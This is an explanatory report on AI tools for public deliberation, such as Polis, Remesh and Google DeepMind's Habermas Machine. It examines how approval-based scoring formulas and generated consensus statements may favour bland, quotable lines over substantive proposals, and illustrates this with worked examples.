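# AI-Mediated Public Deliberation and the Risk of Optimizing for Quotable Consensus

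## What these platforms do and what "quotable" means

Public deliberation is discussion in which people give their reasons, hear other people's and may change their minds before a decision. In AI-mediated deliberation, software may sort opinions, draft text that a divided group could accept, condense thousands of comments or run the discussion itself. It now often relies on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Governments, civic groups and AI companies have all tried such software. Much of it selects text by how many people approve of it, or by a model's prediction of how many would. The worry is that this selection yields short, agreeable lines that are easy to present as what the public thinks but leave a decision-maker with little idea of what people want, why they want it and where they disagree.

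### How governments consult the public

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that tracks this field, defines "deliberation" fairly strictly as weighing evidence and a wide range of perspectives to find common ground. It distinguishes this from debate, where people try to win, bargaining, where they trade concessions, and dialogue, where they seek understanding rather than a decision. It also separates deliberation from "opinion giving", in which people state their views without first having to learn anything or listen to anyone. The OECD considers opinion giving typical of online platforms and town hall meetings, so software called "deliberative" may have only opinion giving to work with.

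A citizens' assembly comes closest to the strict sense. A lottery picks a group that mirrors the population, and the group learns about an issue, discusses it and makes recommendations. The OECD's *Introduction* to its 2026 report on AI and participation counts more than 800 assemblies, juries and similar bodies since 1971. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), which argues for AI support of deliberation, puts the typical assembly at only 50 to 200 people.

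The OECD describes a town hall as a face-to-face meeting where officials give the public information and discuss topics of interest. Anyone can attend, but Enríquez and colleagues point out that the format favors people with time, confidence and speaking skill, and tends to exclude shift workers, working parents and non-native speakers.

Online consultations, where people send in comments or vote on other people's comments, can reach far more of the public. The French government's Grand Débat of 2019 gathered 1.9 million submissions through its online platform, according to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* (2026).

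Organisers sometimes combine the formats. In 2024 the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, ran an assembly of 120 randomly selected citizens on disinformation alongside three online consultations. The OECD reports that nearly 424,000 people took part, casting more than 1.5 million votes and submitting about 3,300 proposals and comments. That is fewer than one proposal or comment per hundred participants, so almost everyone online took part by voting on what other people had written.

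### Fishkin's trilemma

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, gave the field's standard explanation of why these formats all seem to lack something. His trilemma is that familiar institutions achieve only two of three ideals: political equality (everyone's view counts the same), mass participation (as many people as possible take part) and deliberation (people think the matter through together).

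*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of combining equality, broad participation and discussion. A national vote is equal and open to all, but voters don't have to discuss anything first. Online forums can let many people discuss an issue, but organised interests and unequal access skew who gets heard. Structured exercises such as Fishkin's Deliberative Poll are equal and thoughtful, but very few people take part. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire before and after moderated discussion.

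The trade-off persists for two reasons. First, a single voter among millions has almost no effect on the outcome and so has little reason to study the issue, which economists call rational ignorance. The people who do volunteer their time are rarely typical of the rest. Second, facilitated discussion works best with roughly 6 to 12 people, according to the OECD's reading of the research, so every additional thousand participants requires about a hundred more groups, each with a facilitator to train and pay.

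Fishkin does not treat the trilemma as inescapable. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman once proposed a Deliberation Day, on which the whole country would meet in small groups before an election. The obstacle was the size of the undertaking, which AI might make manageable. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues put nearly 1,000 people into 104 online groups with an automated moderator to test whether such groups could do what human-moderated ones do. Enríquez and colleagues note that once software elicits and condenses people's views and moderates the discussion, adding a participant requires more computation but not more staff time.

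The usual argument for AI is therefore about scale, and it is strong. It leaves open what the software should look for when it summarizes the views of ten thousand people on one page.

### Four jobs for the software

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) examined 50 cases from 22 countries and sorted the uses of AI into nine types. Some of them, such as translation and transcription, mainly help people to take part. Four jobs bear more directly on which words come to stand for a group, or on how the group arrives at them:

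- Clustering opinions: participants vote on one another's short statements, and the software groups people who voted alike and shows where the groups agree and where they split. Polis, an open-source platform, works this way.
- Drafting consensus statements: a language model writes candidate texts from the participants' own opinions, and the software offers the group the one it is predicted to like best. The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, is the main example.
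- Summarizing contributions: a model condenses a large body of comments into themes or a report, as Talk to the City does.
- Moderating or facilitating: software runs the conversation. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which Fishkin and colleagues used, hosts video discussions of about ten people, with a speaking queue, 45-second turns, nudges for the silent and interventions against uncivil language.

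Clustering shows how people disagree, while drafting produces a single statement. *Habermolt* (2026), which describes a system of AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, draws this contrast between Polis and the Habermas Machine. Enríquez and colleagues argue that software supports deliberation when it *discovers* agreement among things people wrote, but risks replacing it when it *generates* the agreed text. They have a point, since a participant who reads a statement on Polis knows that some person meant it. But the difference matters less once an organiser needs three lines for the front of a report, because somebody then has to choose among hundreds of statements, and the obvious way to choose is by score.

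Facilitation can affect how readily a group agrees, even though it involves no such choice of text. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) found that groups with an AI facilitator were more likely to end in complete consensus than groups without one.

Most of this remains experimental. *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* (OECD, 2026) notes that 32 of the OECD's 50 cases were pilots or one-off initiatives.

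### Approval as a proxy metric

A proxy metric is something easy to measure that stands in for what one wants, as exam marks stand in for learning. Organisers of public deliberation want people to understand the issue and one another, and to reach a judgement they can defend, but no instrument can measure this directly from a discussion. Endorsement, meaning a participant's stated or predicted agreement with a statement, is much easier to measure. Participants can express it with one click, each person counts equally, and a model can learn to predict it.

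Approval is a reasonable proxy for the public's view, since a statement that most people reject can hardly represent it. The proxy becomes less reliable when software is built to find the statement with the highest score. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

A draft statement's score can be split into two parts. One part reflects how well the draft captures the group's considered judgement, which is the real goal. The other part, the discrepancy, reflects everything else that makes people click "agree", such as pleasant wording, familiar sentiments, and the absence of anything to object to. The highest-scoring of three drafts may well be the best one, but a search through three thousand is far more likely to find a draft with a very large discrepancy.

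According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the harm from optimizing a proxy depends on whether the real goal or the discrepancy between the proxy and that goal is more prone to extreme values. If the real goal has the heavier tail, meaning more very high values, choosing by the proxy remains useful however strongly one optimizes. As the tail of the discrepancy grows heavier, further optimization stops helping, and past some point it makes the real outcome worse.

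Goodhart's law alone does not show that any platform is at fault. Whether approval diverges from good deliberation is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between a group of five and a city of half a million. Still, there are reasons for suspicion. Enríquez and colleagues observe that users may prefer validation to challenge, simplification to nuance and agreement to productive disagreement. Tessler and colleagues, whose lead author also led the Habermas Machine study, warn that simply enlarging the group and optimizing for endorsement might produce short, bland statements with little substance. They add that the machine's statements were informative in the small groups where they tested it.

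People also disagree about the more basic question of what deliberation is for. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) relays the critic Palomo Hernández's argument that any optimization target presupposes an answer. People who think deliberation should end in agreement will see approval as a fairly close proxy for success, but approval may be the wrong measure for those who think deliberation should clarify a conflict.

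### Quotability

This report uses "quotability" as a working term for how suitable a statement is for repeating on its own as the public's view. A quotable statement is widely approved, general, well phrased and given without reasons. No platform reports a quotability score, and no study of deliberation has validated one.

Other fields have studied ideas related to quotability. Clayman (1995), in *Defining moments, presidential debates, and the dynamics of quotability*, studied how news coverage settles on one moment of a presidential debate and treats it as the essence of the debate. Bohn and Ling (2020), in *Catching Attention with Automatic Pull Quote Selection*, trained models to pick the passages that magazines print in large type, and argued that this task differs from summarizing. A passage that is ideal for drawing readers in may not represent the article fairly.

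*You had me at hello* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues, 2012) compared memorable film lines with forgettable ones. The memorable lines were more general, in ways that made them easy to reuse in new contexts, and they used less common words in ordinary sentence patterns. The first finding fits the worry about civic statements rather well, but the second fits it badly, because a bland consensus statement is easy to repeat anywhere but not distinctive enough to remember. Ingredients of quotability such as portability and distinctiveness therefore need to be considered separately, since evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

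### One street, two sentences

Suppose a town council has to decide what to do about Mill Lane, an invented street with a primary school at one end and a row of shops along it. Parents want less traffic. Traders fear for their custom. The council opens an online consultation, and among the entries are these two:

- "Mill Lane should be safe and welcoming for everyone who uses it."
- "Close Mill Lane to through traffic for an hour at the start and end of each school day, keep access for deliveries and disabled drivers, and review the closure after six months."

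Four separate charges against AI-mediated deliberation come up over this pair.

**Broad approval.** The software ranks statements by how many people approve of them. Nearly every parent and trader can click "agree" on the welcoming line, while the closure will please many parents and divide the traders, so the welcoming line goes to the top of the report. The OECD similarly warns that drafting tools may propose "central options" that do not reflect the complexity of a discussion. The result is still true and mildly useful, because the council learns that the traders are not against safety. It would also be wrong to present the closure as what the town wants.

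The text that wins approval has **little content**, in that it commits nobody to much. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) includes a seven-point scale for an AI judge, which runs from a definite stance with concrete details to a statement so vague that it has almost no clear position. The closure proposal belongs near the definite end and the welcoming line well towards the vague end. The welcoming line is clear English, but a council could close the street, widen it or leave it alone, and claim in each case to have followed the line.

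**Separation from reasons.** People repeat a statement without the arguments and dissent behind it. Perhaps a baker wrote that the school run brings in a third of the shop's takings, and a carer that the 8.30 visit to a patient on Mill Lane cannot move. The welcoming line includes neither comment. The closure proposal loses something too, since the six-month review makes sense mainly to a reader who knows what the baker fears. Tessler and colleagues argue that platforms built on short statements and votes may miss the reasoning behind people's positions. Summaries raise a similar problem. People Powered's *AI is changing citizen participation* reports that WeVis, a Thai group that collects public input on constitutional reform, decided against AI summaries because it believes they favour the majority view and let minority views disappear. WeVis instead uses AI to help people find their way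 around the full discussion.

Readers mistake polished wording for substance. A language model could turn the welcoming line into "Mill Lane works best when families, traders and visitors can all share it safely and with confidence", which sounds like the product of long discussion but adds nothing. The OECD notes that many people also assume AI output is neutral and may accept it without further scrutiny. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a worse case, in which a summary sounds reasonable but misreports what participants said.

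A platform can have one of these faults without the others. If parents and traders all wanted a zebra crossing at the school gate, a ranking by approval would put that at the top, and the council would have something definite to build. A clumsy sentence that nobody approves of can also be as empty as the welcoming line.

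## What the scoring formulas reward

Polis and a similar platform, Remesh, rank statements with formulas short enough to work out by hand. Both formulas are designed to favor bridging statements, which win approval from people who otherwise disagree.

### From votes to opinion groups

A Polis conversation starts with a question and some seed statements from the organiser. Participants see one statement at a time and press agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to anyone else's. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, quotes the Polis co-founder Colin Megill explaining that without replies, all the responses fit into a grid that a machine can analyse.

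The platform's developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe what the software does with that grid:

1. It builds a vote matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Where a participant never saw a statement, the software fills the gap with the average vote on it. It drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.
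2. It runs principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions along which people's votes differ most, and keeps the top two. Each participant becomes a point on a flat map, with people who voted alike close together.
3. It runs k-means clustering on the map. This method places k centres, assigns each participant to the nearest, moves each centre to the middle of its members and repeats. Polis tries every k from two to five and keeps the number that gives the tightest, best-separated opinion groups.
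4. It estimates how far each group approves of each statement, and combines the estimates into a score.

The map leaves out much of the variation in votes. In a 2015 consultation on Uber in Taiwan, the first direction captured 22% of that variation and the second 6.2%, so the grouping ignored more than 70% of it. The map usually shows two camps. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, collected the vote records of 119 Polis conversations, and about three quarters of those with a recorded number of groups had two.

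For each group, Polis estimates the approval rate as

(1 + number of agree votes) / (2 + number of all votes).

Passes count among all votes, so a pass lowers the rate as much as a disagreement does. The extra 1 and 2 smooth the rate, so a statement with no votes starts at 1/2, and one with three agreements out of three gets 4/5 instead of 1. Polis then multiplies all the groups' rates together to get the statement's group-informed consensus. *Group Informed Consensus*, a guide from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, presents the score as a guard against the tyranny of the majority. Even one small group can keep a statement's score down by uniting against it, however much everyone else likes it.

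On Remesh, participants type answers to an open question and vote on a sample of other people's answers. The software then infers how they would have voted on the rest. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes using Remesh with samples of the US public to draft rules for AI assistants. The researchers divided participants into groups fixed in advance, such as age bands or religious and non-religious people, and scored each answer by its lowest approval rate in any group.

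### Scoring Mill Lane

Suppose 800 parents and 200 traders vote on the two Mill Lane statements, and both platforms work with those two groups. The street and the figures are invented. In each group, 95% approve the statement about a safe and welcoming street, while 75% of parents and 60% of traders approve the timed closure. Polis gives the welcoming statement 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and the closure 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45. Remesh gives them 0.95 and 0.60.

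The welcoming line outscores the traffic scheme on both platforms, and its score on Polis is twice as high. Most councils would be delighted with a traffic scheme that clear majorities of parents and traders accept, but it scores far below a sentence that gives them almost no information. The scheme's Polis score of 0.45 is also easy to misread as minority support.

Neither formula takes the text as an input. Small and colleagues point out that Polis does no language processing, and that people could just as well vote on pictures or audio. Swapping the two Mill Lane texts while keeping the votes in place would leave the scores unchanged. Connor's article began with a complaint about this from Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a Dutch civic association. His group gave up on Polis after one trial, partly because the software reported consensus among statements that had no substantive connection.

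So a high score is evidence of only one part of quotability, broad approval. It carries no information about content or reasons. The baker's comment about takings is a separate entry with its own score, probably far down the list. The votes also don't record how much anyone cares. A parent's mild approval of the welcoming line counts the same as a trader's hard-won agreement to the closure. In 2021, Small and colleagues planned to add a way to mark a statement as important.

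The arithmetic shows what would happen if vague statements won more approval, but not whether they do. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found no significant link between ambiguity and bridging in four Polis datasets. It scored bridging by the minimum and noted that the product tracks the minimum closely.

### Many dividing lines instead of one

Both scores depend on how people are grouped. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* acknowledges that there is no single right way to group them, and says k-means is very limited in the patterns it can find. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) mainly criticizes this dependence on grouping. On Mill Lane, the biggest divide may be between parents and traders, but a divide between drivers and cyclists could cut across it, and a score based on only one grouping doesn't account for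 that.

Their alternative treats every statement as a possible dividing line. To score a statement x, take another statement y and split the participants into those who approve y and those who don't. See how well x does on each side, repeat for every y, and average the results:

B(x) = (1/m) × Σ b(a₁, a₂; w)

Here m is the number of statements, a₁ and a₂ are the approval rates of x on the two sides of the split, w is the share of people who approve y, and b is a rule that combines these into one number. Blair and colleagues call this a mean split function. Their small example has six voters. Voters 1 to 4 approve x, and voters 1 and 5 approve y. One of y's two approvers approves x, as do three of the other four voters. This split would score 1/2 under Remesh's rule, which takes the lower of the two rates, and 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 under the Polis product.

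They prove that a bridging score is a mean split function exactly when it satisfies three axioms:

- Election additivity: if the same people vote on two batches of statements, the score of x over both batches is the average of its two separate scores, weighted by the size of each batch.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who cast which votes.
- Homogeneity: copying every voter the same number of times leaves the score unchanged.

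The last two are hard to object to. Additivity largely determines the formula, but it also means that ten near-identical statements about parking would count as ten dividing lines. That could matter in practice, since Small and colleagues expect more duplicates as a conversation grows.

The axioms leave open the choice of b, and Polis and Remesh define bridging differently. For example, 100 people might be split into groups of 70 and 30, with 60 of them approving a statement. If the approvals are proportional, 42 people in the large group and 18 in the small one approve, a rate of 0.6 in each. The Polis product is then 0.36 and the Remesh minimum is 0.6. If 30 people in each group approve instead, the rates are 3/7 and 1, so the product rises to 0.43 and the minimum falls to 0.43.

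The product behaves this way because it effectively counts pairs of approvers from opposite groups. There are 42 × 18 = 756 such pairs in the first case and 30 × 30 = 900 in the second. Polis can therefore rank a statement that most of the larger group doesn't approve above one that majorities of both groups approve. Some people will see this as a bug and others as fair protection for a minority. It also complicates the charge of blandness, since a definite demand from a small group can score well under this rule.

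Blair and colleagues develop a score for each view. Pairwise disagreement follows Polis. It looks at every pair of people who approve x, works out the share of all statements on which those two people vote differently, and adds up the results. P-mean bridging follows Remesh, and takes a weighted power mean of the two approval rates:

(w × a₁^p + (1 − w) × a₂^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1, the formula gives the plain approval rate. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lower of the two rates, which is Remesh's rule. The main experiments use this limit.

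The first test used approval ballots from two French presidential elections, which had no missing votes. In the 2007 data, with 2,836 voters and 12 candidates, both new scores ranked the centrist François Bayrou first. He had 47% approval and support across the spectrum. Polis's method ranked him 11th and put Arlette Laguiller first, although her approvers were fewer and more alike. Blair and colleagues blame this failure on the particular grouping that the clustering produced. The 2002 results were less clear. Pairwise disagreement ranked Lionel Jospin first, while p-mean and Polis ranked Jean-Pierre Chevènement first, although he had less approval than Jospin, because his approvers were more varied.

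They also scored a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 voters and 54 comments. The p-mean winner, with 63% approval, argues that no business should pay less than a livable wage and asks why the public should subsidize those that do. The Polis formula's winner, with 59%, warns that customers will face higher prices and may go out less. Both comments give reasons and run past 140 characters. Pairwise disagreement chose the most popular of the three winners, with 72%, which calls the measure "a good if imperfect start" on income inequality. It is also the shortest and most general, and probably the easiest to quote. Here the existing Polis formula chose a more substantive comment than pairwise disagreement, one of its proposed replacements, though this is only one conversation and the votes cover about 16% of the possible voter-comment pairs.

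### A line that everyone approves

Better dividing lines would not help the closure on Mill Lane. Blair and colleagues start from two criteria for bridging. The first, pluralism, is that a statement's approvers should disagree about other things. The second, approval, is that one statement is more bridging than another if it has all of the other's approvers and more. Almost anyone who accepts a timed closure outside a school would presumably also agree that the street should be safe and welcoming. If all of them do, and some people who reject the closure agree too, the approval criterion ranks the statement about a safe and welcoming street higher.

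Both new scores reward universal approval. A statement that everybody approves has an approval rate of 1 on both sides of every split, so p-mean gives it the maximum score of 1. Pairwise disagreement is summed over pairs of approvers, and universal approval gives the largest possible number of pairs. Blair and colleagues show that this score equals the square of the approval rate times the average disagreement among approvers. The welcoming line has 95% approval overall and the closure has 72%, so the closure's approvers would have to disagree with one another about 1.7 times as much for the two to score the same.

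Blair and colleagues know that their scores don't account for meaning, and they close by suggesting that moderators or a language model could rate how substantial each comment is and give platitudes less weight. But as they describe it, this weight applies only when a comment is used to divide participants for scoring other statements, so a platitude's own score could still be the highest in the conversation. Addressing this would take a further step, such as multiplying each statement's score by its own rating for substance. Someone would then have to decide what counts as substance, which the designers of these formulas have so far avoided.

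### What the scores filter out

A good defence of bridging scores is that the usual alternative is worse. The Mill Lane example could include a third statement, "Ban cars from Mill Lane", which 95% of parents and 20% of traders approve.

| Statement | Parents | Traders | Everyone | Polis | Remesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and welcoming for everyone | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Timed closure with exemptions | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
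| Ban cars | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

A simple vote count ranks the car ban above the closure, because parents outnumber traders four to one. Both bridging scores rank the closure well above the ban. One-sided slogans are quotable too, and an organiser who reported the ban as the town's view would mislead the council more seriously than one who reported the welcoming line.

Polis also reports what divides people. For each group, it lists the statements with a high ratio of approval inside the group to approval among everyone else, as long as there are enough votes to trust the ratio. Parents are almost five times as likely as traders to approve the car ban, so the ban would be listed as typical of the parents' group. Even the simplest results display for participants shows a few divisive statements next to the agreed ones. A council that reads the whole report will learn about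 the conflict, and much of the risk comes from people who quote only the top statements from one list. Other methods choose opinions as a set, so that together they represent the range of views. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares bridging with these methods.

### Writing for the score

Participants can find out what scores well. In live Remesh sessions, each participant sees what share of the others agreed with their answer. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges that people on Polis may see results while still taking part.

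The obvious way to raise a statement's rank is to cut whatever somebody might object to. Suppose the closure proposal contains three demands, and each one independently puts off a tenth of each group. About 73% of each group will accept all three, which gives a Polis score of 0.53. Cutting two of the demands raises the score to 0.81, and cutting the third leaves something like the welcoming line.

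Cutting detail doesn't always raise the score, because a detail can answer an objection as well as create one. The six-month review is in the proposal because traders fear losing customers, and keeping it raises the score if it wins over more traders than it loses parents. Bridging scores therefore reward an author who finds a workable compromise, which is a real point in their favour. But they give the same reward, or a larger one, to an author who avoids the subject, which takes much less effort.

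The Uber consultation contained both kinds of agreement. Small and colleagues report that the pro-Uber and anti-Uber groups disagreed about whose drivers were safer but agreed that safety was a top priority. That agreement came from moving to a more general claim. The groups also agreed that Uber drivers should carry liability insurance for passengers, which a regulator can write into a rule.

Agreement is fairly easy to get on Polis. In Gelauff's data, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. Majorities agreed with 84% of participants' own statements, compared with 70% of the organisers' opening ones. This could mean that participants learn to write agreeable statements, but Gelauff can't separate that from the way Polis chooses which statements to show. The figures do suggest that majority agreement alone does little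 to distinguish a statement, and that the statements competing for the top ranks are ones hardly anyone rejects.

People can use a language model to write statements specifically to win agreement. Connor examines a 2023 experiment in which the Polis developers used Claude, Anthropic's model, to summarize residents' comments from a 2018 conversation about improving life in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and then write new ones that were likely to win consensus. One of Claude's statements was "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community", which could equally have come from Mill Lane. The residents' own ten most agreed statements were much more specific. They wanted fibre internet, better traffic flow on Scottsville Road, and officials to abstain from votes on projects they have connections to.

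Connor ranked the residents' statements by agree votes against disagree votes rather than by the Polis product, but the contrast is still informative. The residents' most approved statements included concrete demands, while Claude produced generalities when it wrote for approval. That aim may not be the only cause, because Claude was working from a summary that left out the street and company names. The developers also did not put Claude's statements to a vote in Bowling Green, so nobody knows whether they would have beaten the demand for fibre. The Computational Democracy Project itself warns against engineering false consensus.

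### Few votes and early statements

The Mill Lane scores assumed that everyone voted on everything. Gelauff estimates that in conversations that stay open to many new statements, the median participant votes on about 15% of the available statements. Smoothing then lowers the scores of good statements that few people have seen. A proposal with four votes in each group, all in favour, gets 5/6 × 5/6 = 0.69. It would need close to twenty unanimous votes in each group to overtake the welcoming line. This caution about small samples is sensible, but it gives a lot of influence to whatever decides which statements people see.

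Polis decides that with a lottery, in which each statement's chance of appearing next is proportional to its priority:

priority = [agree rate × (1 − pass rate) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

S is the number of votes so far, and the last factor is a bonus for new statements that shrinks as votes come in. E measures how far a statement separates people on the map, so it gives some help to divisive statements, but the agree rate favors widely accepted ones. After ten votes, the smoothed rate is 11/12 for a statement that everyone accepted and 1/12 for one that everyone rejected. The formula squares this ratio of 11, so if E is equal, people are 121 times as likely to see the accepted statement next. After thirty votes, they are 961 times as likely.

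Early passes can greatly reduce a statement's chance of being shown. If the first three voters pass, the first two factors both fall to 0.2. If all three agree instead, both rise to 0.8, which makes the statement 256 times as likely to appear next, again for equal E. The button reads "Pass / Unsure", and people are probably less sure about a proposed closure with exemptions and a review date than about a call for a welcoming street. If so, the lottery would disadvantage detailed proposals before many people had seen them, but nobody appears to have tested this.

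Not every Polis result has this tilt. Gelauff found that the software gave all statements equal priority until January 2018, and did so again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug. Gelauff proposes comparing conversations from the different periods, which could show how much the lottery matters.

Under any lottery, the number of votes a statement gets depends partly on when it was submitted. People who come early miss later statements unless they return, and only about 8.5% of participants are known to do so. Small and colleagues acknowledge that early statements collect more votes as a result.

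Missing votes also make the groups unreliable. Blair and colleagues hid part of the French ballots and checked whether each method could still recover the ranking it had produced from the full ballots. The two new scores held up well, but Polis's method got noticeably worse once fewer than half the votes were visible. When the researchers imitated the Polis lottery and left only a small share of votes visible, its ranking tended to run opposite to the full-ballot ranking. Across the Polis datasets in a public library of voting data, the median share of visible votes is 15.5%. However, an election with 12 or 16 candidates is not much like a conversation with hundreds of statements, and the researchers clustered the voters once at the end, whereas Polis updates its groups as votes arrive. Because of this updating, the final groups depend on the sequence of updates that produced them. When Gelauff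 recomputed the number of groups from the final votes alone, it matched the number Polis had reported in 70 of 112 conversations. In most of the others, the recomputed number was higher.

Adding a group favours uncontroversial statements, even if nobody changes a vote, because the formula multiplies the groups' approval rates. Suppose the software splits the Mill Lane traders into two groups, shopkeepers and café owners, and 60% of each approve the closure. The closure's score falls from 0.45 to 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.27. The welcoming line's score falls only from 0.90 to 0.86, so it is now more than three times the closure's.

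Remesh's minimum would stay at 0.60 in this case, but it has a similar weakness when organisers define many groups. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe encountering this problem in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, which covers their work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. When participants were grouped by age, gender, religiosity and so on, a low rate in one group could rule out a statement that bridged the main conflict, and that rate might only be a wrong guess about votes nobody had cast. They therefore added a second list of candidate statements, chosen by the method the social network X uses to select its Community Notes, and kept every statement on either list.

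## The Habermas Machine experiments

Polis and Remesh rank sentences that participants have written, but the Habermas Machine also writes the sentences, so predicted approval affects their wording as well as their ranking. Google DeepMind built it to produce statements that a small group will endorse, and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher whose work underlies much of the theory of deliberative democracy. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) studied it with 5,734 participants in the UK. The data come from 2023 and the language model, Chinchilla, from 2022, so the system is well behind what a laboratory could build now. Even so, the results give some reason to think that AI-written consensus need not be empty, at least in groups of five.

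### From private opinions to a group statement

Groups usually had five members and covered three questions in about an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Members dealt only with the software and never with one another. Each question went through seven steps:

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with some justification.
2. A generative model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
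3. A personalized reward model, which is a smaller language model trained on earlier participants' choices, predicts how each member would rank the drafts. It takes in the question, one member's opinion and one draft, and outputs a score for how much that member would like the draft.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election. It repeats the process to get several winners, four of them according to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the web forum LessWrong.
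5. Participants rate and rank those winners, and a real election picks one.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the chosen statement. The generative model drafts revised statements from the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner, and the software and the participants choose among them as before.
7. Participants say whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

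The developers trained the system mainly for endorsement, but also for argument quality. They trained the generative model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly for the quality of the argument, whether or not they agreed with it. They trained the reward model mainly on how participants ranked statements, and its predictions of endorsement determined which drafts people saw.

### A worked election

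Both elections use the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. Suppose the machine is mediating between a parent, a trader and a carer on Mill Lane, and has three drafts: the line about a safe and welcoming street, the timed closure and the car ban. The reward model predicts these rankings:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Car ban | Timed closure | Welcoming line |
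| Trader | Welcoming line | Timed closure | Car ban |
| Carer | Timed closure | Welcoming line | Car ban |

The parent and the carer prefer the closure to the welcoming line, and the trader and the carer prefer it to the car ban, so it wins both comparisons 2–1. Under the Schulze method, a candidate that beats every other candidate wins, so the group sees the closure.

All three members might have clicked "agree" on the welcoming line, which would have put it at the top on Polis. A ranking records which of two acceptable statements a person prefers, so mild approval from everyone is not enough to win. The welcoming line can still win if people prefer it. For example, a carer who doubts that the exemptions cover the 8.30 visit might rank the welcoming line first, and it would then beat each of the others 2–1.

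The method lets a majority override a minority, a weakness the Polis product lacks. If the carer adopted the parent's ranking, the car ban would beat both other drafts 2–1, even though the trader ranks it last. Only the drafts on offer or the critiques could protect the trader.

Sometimes no candidate beats all the others. In a group of seven, the ban might beat the closure 5–2, the closure beat the welcoming line 5–2, and the welcoming line beat the ban 4–3. The Schulze method then rates each chain of victories by its weakest link. The chain from the ban through the closure to the welcoming line has strength 5, while the welcoming line's direct win over the ban has strength 4, so the ban ranks above the welcoming line. The ban also ranks above the closure, by 5 to 4, and therefore wins.

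The developers chose this method partly because near-copies of a draft don't split its vote, which is useful when one model writes 16 drafts from the same five opinions.

An earlier version of the system worked differently. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, predicted how strongly each member would agree with a draft and combined the scores directly:

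W = [(1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here n is the number of members, uᵢ is member i's predicted agreement and α sets how much extra weight the least satisfied members get. This is the same power mean as in p-mean bridging, with p = 1 − α, but taken over individual people. At α = 0 it is the average, at α = 1 it becomes a product, and as α grows it approaches the lowest score in the group.

When Bakker and colleagues tested these settings with real participants, they found no reliable difference between them in the average or lowest rating. The choice of formula matters a good deal on Polis but had little effect here, possibly because the 16 drafts for each group were too alike.

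In their 2026 paper on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues explain the move to rankings by noting that adding up scores assumes one person's strong dislike is comparable with another's, and that it invites people to exaggerate.

### Human drafts and AI drafts

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. Mediators received instructions on writing a good group statement and a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The other members compared one human statement with one from the machine and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

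The machine had a real but modest lead over amateur mediators, who came from the same pool as the other participants. A professional might have done better. Length may also have helped the machine, since participants tended to like longer statements and its statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the human ones. But the machine kept its lead in endorsement after the researchers controlled for length.

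The statements are well over a hundred words long, too long to be slogans. The best evidence on their content comes from 155 outside raters, who found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less illogical than the human ones. The raters also thought the machine's statements captured the majority view better and were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. That last rating is the main basis for calling them less biased. The raters saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly, included the minority view or were polarizing. The paper's abstract attributes the ratings for informativeness, clarity and lack of bias to the participants, but the detailed results attribute them to these outside raters.

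The finding on informativeness counts against the charge that the machine's statements have little content. But it is only a comparison, and a statement can be more informative than an amateur's and still leave a council unsure what to do. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* has since tested this more directly by scoring the ambiguity of the machine's statements on eight topics.

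Polished wording is harder to rule out as an explanation. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly why people preferred their system's statements, which also received more top marks for quality and may have been better written. To test whether the system was producing text that anybody would like, they silently left out the opinions of one or two of a group's five members when generating some statements. The excluded members agreed with these statements less than the other members did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated the quality about the same.

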